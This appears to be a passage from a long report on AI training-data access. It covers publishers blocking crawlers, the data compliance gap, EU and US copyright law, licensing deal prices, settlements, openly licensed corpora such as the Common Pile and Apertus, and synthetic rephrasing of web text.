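Publishers rarely block OpenAI without also blocking Common Crawl. Of the sites in the 2024 audit that barred at least one listed organization, 91.5% barred OpenAI and 83.4% barred Common Crawl. Site owners block Common Crawl because any AI company can download its archive. Linguists and historians can download it too, and more than 10,000 research articles have reportedly cited it.

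Common Crawl keeps a public registry of sites that have asked it not to crawl them. Tobitt found the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Associated Press, Reuters and Le Monde on it, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news websites. In a June 2026 letter, Digital Content Next suggested that Common Crawl may have made inaccurate or misleading statements to publishers about removals.

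Deleting publishers' pages from past crawls, as the letter demanded, would affect newcomers most. Companies that downloaded the archive in 2023 and FineWeb's users still have their copies. A group that started next year would get only what was left and couldn't fully repeat earlier work. Deletion could remove a lot of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages.

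The Internet Archive, whose main purpose is preservation, is losing access too. An earlier Nieman Lab report, cited by Deck, said that more than 340 local news outlets were limiting what it could collect. In the 2024 audit, about a third of the sites that barred at least one organization on the list barred the Internet Archive. Restricting web archives makes crawler blocks harder to study, because researchers depend on those archives. Longpre and colleagues relied on the Internet Archive for old robots.txt files, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti relied on Common Crawl. Fan and colleagues left the Guardian out of their timeline of blocks because they couldn't retrieve its history through the Internet Archive.

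Cases of sites blocking a university's own crawler are harder to find, and nobody seems to have counted them, perhaps because most academic groups use Common Crawl and never ask a publisher directly. Some sites probably block academic crawlers by accident. Longpre and colleagues found that sites whose terms allow non-commercial use often had a robots.txt that blocked crawlers regardless of purpose.

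### What a model loses by obeying

Fan and colleagues defined the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained only on sites that permit crawling. They measured it in two ways, using models with 1.5 billion parameters and text from FineWeb-Edu.

The team removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, barred at least one of the crawlers on their list, which cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained one model from scratch on the full corpus and another on the permitted part, using 100 billion tokens for each. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the permitted text to simulate a future in which all of them opt out. This cut another 4% of tokens.

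| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | 42.5 |
| Permitted sites only | 42.8 |
| Permitted sites without news publishers | 42.6 |

The gap was therefore about zero, with the model trained on permitted sites slightly ahead. That lead depends on one test, WinoGrande, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on permitted sites scored 57.5 and the model trained on the full corpus scored 52.2, where guessing would get 50. On the other nine tests, the full-corpus model averaged 0.3 points more, and neither difference means much.

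On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained on permitted sites did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead a model. Removing news publishers didn't hurt its knowledge of current or political facts. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish the news. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page, and after the team removed blocked sites, 0.267% still did. A blog that had copied an article in full, for example, remained in the permitted corpus because the blog didn't block crawlers. About three quarters of the overlap therefore survived, which helps developers who obey the blocks but leaves some of the newspaper's text in their training data.

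**Adding blocked text late.** The team also tried a cheaper method than training two models from scratch. They continued training a model that had seen only permitted text, while gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model. One version continued with permitted text alone. Each of the others also got blocked text from one field, in the same proportion as in the original corpus. The next table gives scores for the longest runs, which used 1.6 trillion permitted tokens followed by 100 billion tokens in this final stage.

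| Text in the last stage | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Health and science facts | Reuters news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted only | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 |
| With blocked news | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| With blocked medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| With blocked maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 |

Blocked text made a consistent difference only in medicine, where it added 1.6 points on one test and 2.4 on the other. Nine medical sites, including WebMD, BioMed Central and the JAMA Network, supplied about 10 billion blocked tokens, ten times as many as the ten news sites. A few publishers hold a lot of medical text, and blogs copy it less freely than they copy news.

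The biomedical result is plausible but weakly supported. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, adding the medical sites lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4 to 57.0. The permitted corpus had 4.5 trillion tokens, so if the blocked medical sites were sampled in proportion to their size, they would have supplied only about 0.2 billion of the last 100 billion tokens in the longer run. That is very little text to produce a two-point gain, and each score appears to come from a single run.

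### How far the result stretches

Some of the researchers who ran the study also build Apertus, a fully open Swiss model that respects opt-outs, so they have an interest in showing that compliance does a model little harm. They are open about the limits of their experiments, though, the most obvious of which is model size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can't retain much of its training text, so removing some of that text affects it less. On four-choice questions about New York Times articles, where guessing would get 25%, the model trained on the full corpus scored 28.9% and the one trained on permitted sites scored 27.5%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 89.8%. Larger models might lose much more, or they might make up for missing articles by learning the same facts elsewhere.

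The design also does not test whether having less text harms a model. Both models trained from scratch saw 100 billion tokens, and even the permitted corpus contained far more than that. The missing 8% would matter to a developer that wants to use every good token on the web, although repeating some pages could make up for part of it.

A more serious problem is that even the "full" corpus left out many blocked pages. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt when it fetches a page. The full corpus therefore includes pages that owners closed after Common Crawl visited, but not pages that were already closed. If a newspaper blocked Common Crawl in 2023, its articles from 2024 are in neither corpus. The experiment measures what a developer loses by leaving out old text whose owners later blocked crawlers. It provides little evidence about the loss of new reporting, where academic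 researchers are furthest behind.

The result also reflects conditions in January 2025, before the allowlists and Cloudflare's default blocks, and it covers only English text and robots.txt. Respecting terms of service as well would remove far more than 8%. BetaKit quotes Longpre as predicting that developers who respect robots.txt will produce worse models. Fan and colleagues found almost no such effect on general knowledge, which is good evidence that universities can still train useful small models on permitted text. His prediction could still be right for large models, specialist fields and recent events.

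### European law favours researchers

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives scientists more freedom than companies to mine text and data, which means copying works so that software can analyse them. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example in machine-readable form. Article 3 covers universities, other non-profit research organizations, and cultural institutions such as libraries when they mine text for scientific research. Owners can't opt out of Article 3 or override it with a contract.

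A newspaper's opt-out can therefore bind a company in Paris but not a university in the same city. In other countries, contracts may matter more. Canada has considered a copyright exception for AI training, but Paul Banwatt, a lawyer in Toronto, told BetaKit that rights holders would probably keep restricting access through their terms of service even if the exception became law.

Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting sites' machine-readable opt-outs. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed.

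In practice the research exception is limited. A university still needs lawful access, so it has to subscribe to a paywalled journal before mining it. The right to copy a page doesn't help a university if Cloudflare blocks its crawler. The exception also doesn't clearly allow a fully open project to publish the text it has copied. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the German version to LAION, a non-profit that had released a free dataset for training image models, even though companies also used the dataset. But LAION had published links and captions, not the pictures. A text corpus of links alone would be much less useful, because many of the pages would have changed, vanished or blocked crawlers by the time another team tried to fetch them.

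An organization can also lose the research exception if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results. American researchers have no equivalent exception and must rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

### Signals that could separate research from business

Robots.txt identifies crawlers by name, not by purpose, so a publisher can't easily use it to refuse OpenAI but help a university. Longpre and colleagues proposed letting site owners choose how others may use their pages. A site could then permit search engines, non-commercial AI, or only AI that credits its sources.

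The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has worked on such a vocabulary for nearly two years. In an update on the project, the IETF explains that preferences should concern what someone does with a page, not which tools they use, since search engines and accessibility software also rely on AI. The September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has three categories (AI training, AI use and search) but none for research.

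Its definition of AI training covers only generative models, so a university could still train a spam detector or a quality classifier on a page whose publisher refuses AI training. But if the university trained a small language model to study how it learns, the definition would cover that model just as it covers OpenAI's.

Earlier IETF drafts said more about research. In August 2025, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2025) gave the example of an educational institution that ignores a training opt-out so that scholars can develop research tools, and the September draft listed scholarship, research and preservation among the priorities that could justify overriding a preference. The current version by Keller and Thomson does not specify when to follow a preference, though it says that existing copyright exceptions still apply. The change matters little to a European university with a legal exception,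 but an American one has lost wording that it could have shown to a cautious ethics board.

A simpler proposal has moved faster. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft that adds one entry to robots.txt that lets a site refuse AI training by every participating company at once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have said they will support it. According to Abu-Fadel, Anthropic has already started, OpenAI plans to follow within months and Google in 2027, while Meta hasn't committed. Cooper notes that the draft has no official status at the IETF but could become the standard in practice because these companies are so large.

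Alex Springer of SPUR, the publishers' coalition, objects that the draft opt-out treats training as allowed unless the owner refuses. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, calls it "window dressing" because the four companies backing it haven't promised to stop buying data from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google, the opt-out entry will also stop Gemini from drawing on a site's pages to support its answers. Refusing training may therefore make a site less visible.

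The new entry doesn't mention research either, but it could help researchers indirectly. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of commercial models now has to stop Common Crawl from collecting them. With a signal about use, the publisher could allow collection but refuse AI training, and historians and linguists would keep their access. This would work only if Common Crawl passed the signal on with each page and companies obeyed it there too, which is the promise that Bannister says is missing.

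A signal that allowed training for research would face harder problems. A publisher can't see what happens to a page after a crawler takes it, and companies have repeatedly built products on datasets that non-profits made. Fully open projects would gain little from permission for non-commercial use, because companies can use whatever those projects release. The signal would mainly help groups that keep the text private and publish their findings.

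Allowlists may help those groups sooner than a new standard would. The Wall Street Journal already lists more than 60 approved bots and could add a university's or an archive's crawler. The publisher would know who was collecting its pages, could set conditions, and could remove the crawler from the list if the text turned up in a commercial model. Libraries or research councils could negotiate for many universities at once to spread the cost.

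## The price of licensed and commissioned data

Many publishers that block crawlers will sell access to the same pages. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. The table lists some deals with known prices. The last row comes from a Belgian news report linked in White's *Pay Us for Our Content* (2026), and the other rows come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

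| Seller and buyer | Content | Sum | Term | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Current and archived news | over $250 million | 5 years | yes |
| Reddit, Google | Feed of users' posts | about $60 million a year | recurring | no |
| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | Magazine archives | at least $16 million a year | multi-year | no |
| Taylor & Francis, Microsoft | Academic journals and textbooks | about $10 million | unclear | no |
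| HarperCollins, Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 per title | unclear | no |
| Mediahuis, Google (2026) | unclear | €40 million (reported) | unclear | unclear |

Reliable prices for 2026 are scarce, so the Mediahuis deal may not be the year's largest. Publishers kept signing deals. In November the Associated Press became the first news publisher that Anthropic paid, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported a multi-year agreement later that month.

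Both sellers already had licensing deals: the Associated Press with OpenAI and Google, and Condé Nast with OpenAI. Even the News Corp deal may be less exclusive than it looks, because News Corp was publicly demanding payment from "AI giants" in November 2026. Licensing therefore shuts out developers that can't pay, but usually not rich labs whose rivals have already signed a deal.

The News Corp deal costs OpenAI an average of $50 million a year. That is 18 times the estimated cost of training Olmo 3, and 100 times a $500,000 research grant, which would be a good size for a university computer science project. Frontier labs seldom publish their training budgets, but the first three deals in the table would together cost about 13% of the invented lab's $1 billion budget.

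Nobody licenses a whole pretraining corpus this way. HarperCollins's price works out to five cents a token if a book has 100,000 tokens. At that rate, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would cost $295 billion. Most web pages are worth far less than a book. Freepik, an image library, sold about 200 million pictures to AI firms for two to four cents each. At three cents a page, the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates would cost $291 million. A frontier lab could perhaps afford that, but someone would also have to negotiate with millions of site owners.

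Labs may not want most of these articles for training. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes permission to display News Corp's journalism in answers to users' questions and to "enhance its products". Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Some deals still cover both training and display, including one in which Amazon pays the New York Times $20–25 million a year. But if labs mainly buy articles so that a chatbot can look up today's news, the deals improve the product much more than the underlying model. Academic researchers who train models would then lose less by going without such deals than the prices suggest.

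### What the deal surveys found

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort the market by how buyers pay.

| Type | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song, image or minute of video | Unpublished video at $1–4 a minute |
| Licence for a collection | Access for a limited time | Reddit and Google |
| Service | Labelling or cleaning of existing data | Scale AI, which organizes workers to label data |
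| Commission | New data made to order | Mercor, which hires experts for AI labs |
| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl |

Per-unit pricing should suit small buyers best because it avoids most of the fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small budget, but it helps only if the units are cheap. At HarperCollins's price, a $500,000 grant buys 100 books, or about 10 million tokens.

Payment isn't always in cash. News Corp gets part of its fee as credit for using OpenAI's models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that publishers who build those models into their own systems will find it harder to leave.

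*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 transactions. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, followed by Google with six and Perplexity with three. Four of the 73 are lawsuits rather than transactions, including the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, and two of the four count towards OpenAI's total. Without all four, OpenAI still accounts for 22 of 69, or about a third.

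Only 16 of the 73 deals have a public price. Jia and colleagues add up 15 of these prices to get $677.3 million, but the total includes five years of payments for the News Corp deal and one year for the Reddit deal, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the market. The News Corp deal makes up 37% of the total.

Six of the 73 transactions mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those has a public figure, $2,500 per book. That matches the HarperCollins deal, in which the author gets half of the $5,000. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that creators received money in seven of 24 major deals, a much higher share, partly because their list includes Mercor, which pays experts by the hour. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

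These revenue-sharing figures are an imperfect test of the publishers' claim that licensing pays for new writing. A newspaper can spend licence income on reporters' salaries without giving them royalties, though Le Monde does both and passes 25% to its journalists. Reddit's users and academic authors get no salary from the seller, so without a share of the revenue they aren't paid at all.

Both surveys rely on public announcements, so they miss secret deals. Both also come from people with a stake in the subject. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work for a company in the data market. Jia, Oala and colleagues propose a new kind of data exchange, and Oala works for another company, Brickroad.

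### Experts, training environments and users

Some of the most expensive training data is commissioned from experts rather than collected from the web. A lab that wants better answers about bees, for example, can hire entomologists to write hard questions, model answers and marking guides. Mercor finds such experts, and the lab usually pays their hourly rate plus a markup. By September 2025, Mercor's annualised revenue had reached about $450 million, or two thirds of the $677.3 million total that Jia and colleagues found in disclosed licences.

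Meta paid far more, $14.3 billion, for a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, but it was buying part of a business, so the price is a poor measure of what data costs.

Labs also need training environments, which are software in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. An environment might contain a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass only when the bug is gone. The model tries many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A lab can reuse one environment for any number of attempts, so it pays mainly for the design and for the chips to run it. Neither deal survey's published table includes a sale of environments, so it is hard to say how much labs spend on them.

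A third source is the lab's own users. Their conversations show what people ask for, which answers they accept and where they have to correct the model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit exchange, in which people get a free or subsidized service and the terms of service let the company train on what they type. The company doesn't pay users for the data, but it needs a popular product to collect it, and a university can't easily buy one.

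Commissioned examples and user chats probably separate frontier labs from outsiders more than web text now does. Fan and colleagues found that obeying crawler blocks barely hurt a small model's performance, partly because blogs republish the news. Nobody republishes a lab's commissioned examples or chats. Money also goes further on expertise than on web pages, because post-training relies on small, carefully made datasets, while pretraining relies on volume. If an expert costs $100 an hour including the markup, a $500,000 grant buys 5,000 hours of work and Mercor's yearly revenue buys 4.5 million.

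The evidence for this is indirect. Spending shows what labs believe is worth buying, but no public experiment has compared how much web text, expert data and user data each add to a frontier model. Sharing could also close part of the gap. A research council could commission a set of expert-written examples and publish it, as Hugging Face published its web dataset FineWeb. Outsiders can also train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and so benefit somewhat from data they never see.

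Fully open projects may be unable to use high-quality proprietary data even if they can pay for it, because they publish their training data. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that such data improves models but that its owners are unlikely to let anyone publish it. Some of these projects now publish most, but not all, of their training data so that they can use material they aren't allowed to release.

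### Settlements and fair-use rulings

Labs have also paid for text after taking it. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to AP (2026). The settlement is more than twice the total that Jia and colleagues found in disclosed licences.

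The settlement was about piracy. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic broke the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". At trial the damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that gets its books lawfully doesn't face such damages. Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are still suing.

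American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They have reached different conclusions in the main AI training cases.

| Case | Ruling on fair use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal, September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training was fair use, but the pirated library wasn't | Settled |
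| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair use, because the authors argued their case poorly | As of July 2026, trial scheduled on other issues |
| Combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet | Awaiting a decision |

Ross Intelligence trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross in the first American appeals court decision on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). It is unclear how widely the ruling applies, because Ross's product generated no text and competed directly with Thomson Reuters. The court also called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

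Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. There are few ways to word a headnote that restates a judge's point of law.

Meta won its case, but according to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge's view was that training a language model on copyrighted work is usually not fair use. Other authors with better evidence could therefore win.

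The next major decision will come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is overseeing a dozen or more combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid, 10.8 million works would cost about $32 billion, although a news article would presumably be worth less than a book.

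Individual judges are also hard to predict. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes an October 2026 hearing where a California judge appeared open to Anthropic's claim that training on song lyrics is fair use. Later that month, she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In November, a ruling went against music publishers in a dispute over more than 20,000 songs, but the court let them amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

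### How licences can make fair use harder to claim

The deals and the lawsuits affect each other through the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm. The more labs pay for training data, the easier it is for a publisher to argue that copying without payment harms an existing market. The trial judge in the Ross case went further, ruling that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). In the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that robust licensing markets already exist.

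The law professor Matthew Sag disputes this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026). He argues that copyright owners can't control markets for uses that transform their work, that companies sign some licences only to get access or avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible. The price estimates above support the last point for books, but they support it less clearly for web pages, which are estimated at a few cents each.

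If the Copyright Alliance's argument succeeds, frontier labs' licensing deals could raise costs for everyone else. OpenAI can pay a publisher $50 million a year to keep good relations, but a court might treat that contract as evidence that a university could also have bought a licence. A non-commercial project would have a better case on the first fair-use factor, the purpose of the use, though it might have to go to court to find out whether that is enough.

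### Who has most to fear from a lawsuit

The digital-rights group EFF warns that copyright suits could leave AI in the hands of an oligopoly. Ross is the clearest example of how that might happen. It closed its platform in 2021, five years before the appeal was decided, and blamed the cost of the litigation. Even with more money, Ross might not have survived. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* summarizes Thomson Reuters' account, in which Ross got the headnotes through another company after Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence.

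A common argument is that copyright owners sue defendants who can pay. The best-known cases are against OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. The New York Times has spent over $20 million on its suit and could never recover that much from an academic group with a budget of $2 million. In the Anthropic case, the authors' lawyers alone received more than $101 million. Ross, which was also sued, was small, but it was selling a cheaper substitute for the plaintiff's product, which few research groups do. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a tally of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by March 2026. Sorting those suits by the size of the defendant would be a good test of the argument.

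Even if the reply is right about who gets sued, small groups may give up more data. A university's lawyers can reject a dataset over a risk that never materializes, and a publisher that doesn't expect damages can still demand that a project delete its corpus. Publishing the data increases the risk, and Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to release less data.

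A win for OpenAI in the New York case would make it safer for academic researchers to train on pages they already have, but it wouldn't give them access to pages that sites block. If the publishers win, a frontier lab can settle or buy licences, but a fully open project would need a licence that also lets it give the text away. None of the deals with known prices appears to include that right.

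## Shared corpora and synthetic text as substitutes for fresh web data

A fully open project can avoid this licensing problem by training only on text that anyone is free to republish. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of such text from 30 sources. The team knew of no larger collection of its kind when they released it in June 2025.

### Openly licensed text

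The sources include American patents and court decisions, British parliamentary debates, books published before 1929, open-access papers, Wikipedia, program code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. The team accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, which excludes the non-commercial licences that some open-access publishers now recommend.

Ordinary web pages were harder to collect. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages that mention a suitable Creative Commons licence. Such a mention can refer to a single photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. A beekeeper's page on wintering hives would be missing unless its owner had added a licence. The team also avoided text written by language models, because nobody has established whether the output of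 a model trained on unlicensed text can be freely licensed.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the collection by training small models on equal amounts of text from different corpora. Models trained on the Common Pile outscored those trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test. Models trained on FineWeb, whose pages mostly have no open licence, did better on most tests, but the Common Pile models scored highest on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. They did much worse on HellaSwag, which involves choosing how an ordinary scene continues, and on PIQA, which covers practical tasks. The researchers cite work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile has little of.

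The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The first used 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and token budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on code but was again weak on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second used 2 trillion tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2.

Those rival models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved to far larger corpora. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. The Common Pile has far less text than that. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to train on some sources up to 16 times.

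Its main advantage is legal. Rights holders have used takedown notices against the Pile, an earlier public corpus. A university takes much less legal risk by publishing a model trained on openly licensed text. Some risk remains because people sometimes post other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant.

### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

Apertus is a family of fully open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Its developers use public datasets of web text and leave out sites that refuse AI crawlers. They trained Apertus 1.0, released in September 2025, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* how they trained those models on another 2 to 4 trillion tokens to make Apertus 1.5, which also accepts images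 and sound.

The project applies opt-outs retroactively, so if a site blocks crawlers this year, the team also removes its pages from earlier crawls. This respects owners who learned about AI training too late to object. The permitted part of any old crawl therefore shrinks as more owners opt out, and a team that repeats the recipe in 2028 will have less text from 2019 than Apertus did. The rule can't undo past training. Apertus 1.5 started from the finished weights of Apertus 1.0, which was trained on pages whose owners may have opted out since.

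The project has no recorded preference for most sites, so how much data a developer loses by complying depends on how it treats them. In MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with their images, excluding the sites known to have opted out removes about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites that appear in the project's database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. The team chose the first rule, so it assumes permission for more than nine tenths of the dataset. Some other image datasets record only where an image is hosted, which makes this kind of filtering impossible.

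Apertus also excludes datasets with restrictive licences, but this offers less protection than the Common Pile's rule. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the open licence on a collection such as FineWeb doesn't cover the individual pages in it.

The next table gives average scores from Xu and colleagues for base models, which have only been pretrained. The open-weight models for comparison are Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

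| Tests | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 66.9 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 73.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 60.1 | 47.3 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, maths and code | 34.0 | 53.1 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 58.3 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual | 50.3 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 53.6 |

Apertus scores close to Qwen3.5 on general language and multilingual tests, but far behind it on knowledge and reasoning. Missing websites probably explain little of that gap, since Llama 3.1, whose developer made no comparable promise about opt-outs, scores no higher on knowledge than Apertus. Qwen's developers haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of Qwen's lead comes from better web text and how much from synthetic data or longer training.

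The second version of Apertus improved sharply on the first in reasoning, maths and code without any new supply of recent web pages that outsiders couldn't get. The team used existing public datasets and, in the last main stage of pretraining, raised maths and code from 15% of the text to 41%. Better-chosen shared data can evidently help a model catch up considerably.

### Rewriting old pages

Developers can also get more out of the web pages they already have through synthetic rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites the pages in forms that are easier to learn from.

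1. The developer picks a page from an archive, such as the beekeeper's.
2. A small model receives the page with an instruction, for example to turn it into a table and add a question that the table answers.
3. The model writes a table of winter tasks by month, followed by a question such as when to check the hive's food stores.
4. Other instructions turn the same page into a list of common questions, a tutorial or a maths problem about how much sugar a colony needs.
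5. The developer mixes the new versions with unaltered web text and trains on both.

When a model rewrites a web page, the facts come from the page, so the model doesn't need to have learned much about the subject. An older approach uses a large model to write textbooks or stories without a source page, which costs more and limits the text to what the model learned in training.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues published the most systematic comparison, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, in April 2026. They generated over a trillion tokens, trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of each mixture, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Each mixture that included rewritten text was half ordinary web text that scored well for educational value. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 rewrote the text for the results in this table.

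| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with low educational scores | 8.83 |
| Web pages with high educational scores | 11.82 |
| Low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials, plus high-scoring pages | 12.99 |
| DataComp-LM's filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| High-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials, plus high-scoring pages | 14.30 |
| The same, rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| The same, rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |

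The third row matters most for a group short of text, because replacing half of the good pages with rewritten poor ones improved the model. A developer can therefore turn pages that a quality filter would discard into useful training data. Results varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points across runs with different random seeds, which is small compared with most of these gaps.

Large rewriting models weren't worth their cost. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model produced slightly worse training text than the 1-billion-parameter one (14.76 against 15.31). *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), by DatologyAI, also found little benefit from rewriting models above 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues used these results to make FinePhrase, a free corpus of 486 billion rewritten tokens. This took about 14,700 H100 hours, or $29,400 at $2 an hour. An earlier dataset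 of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours, or $704,000. An academic group could pay for a corpus like FinePhrase, and others could then use it without paying to make it again.

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports that its rewritten text raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 7.1 points over RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the rewritten pages came from a better corpus than RedPajama. The gain over Nvidia's rewritten text, a stronger baseline, was 2.6 points. In the same study, training on model-written continuations of existing pages worked only slightly better than repeating the originals. Text written to fill gaps in the web, such as conversations, helped much more.

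Rewritten text may improve scores partly because it resembles the tests. Rewriting pages as tables raised scores on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over the DataComp-LM corpus, and Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data from text that merely matches a benchmark's format. But rewritten text did worse than ordinary web text on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests where the Comma models were weak. Training on rewritten tutorials alone gave a score of 12.32, compared with 14.30 for a mixture that included the original text. Keeping the originals is also the usual protection against model collapse.

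Openly licensed text and rewritten text therefore both lack casual writing by ordinary people. Outsiders can still get this writing more easily than any other part of the web, because small sites rarely block crawlers and the old archives contain many of them.

### Errors that rewriting passes on

In a sample of 1,000 maths problems, SmolLM2, the small model used to generate FinePhrase, wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but models trained on its text performed worse. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Niklaus and colleagues blame this monotony for the worse performance and conclude that variety matters more than tidy formatting. They also note that a well-formatted answer can still have wrong arithmetic.

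Training on rewritten web text can raise benchmark scores even when the text is false. A model can improve on a reading test while learning incorrect arithmetic. Rewriting can also make bad source material look better. If a page wrongly advises beekeepers to open their hives every day in January, rewriting it produces a neat list of questions and answers with the same advice. A search for the original wording will no longer find it, and a filter that judges form is even less likely to reject it.

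### Corpora from a chip maker

Much of the recent supply of shared corpora comes from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. It publishes Nemotron-CC, a set of Common Crawl pages sorted by quality, along with rewritten versions of the best ones. It also gives away large collections of code, mathematics and training conversations.

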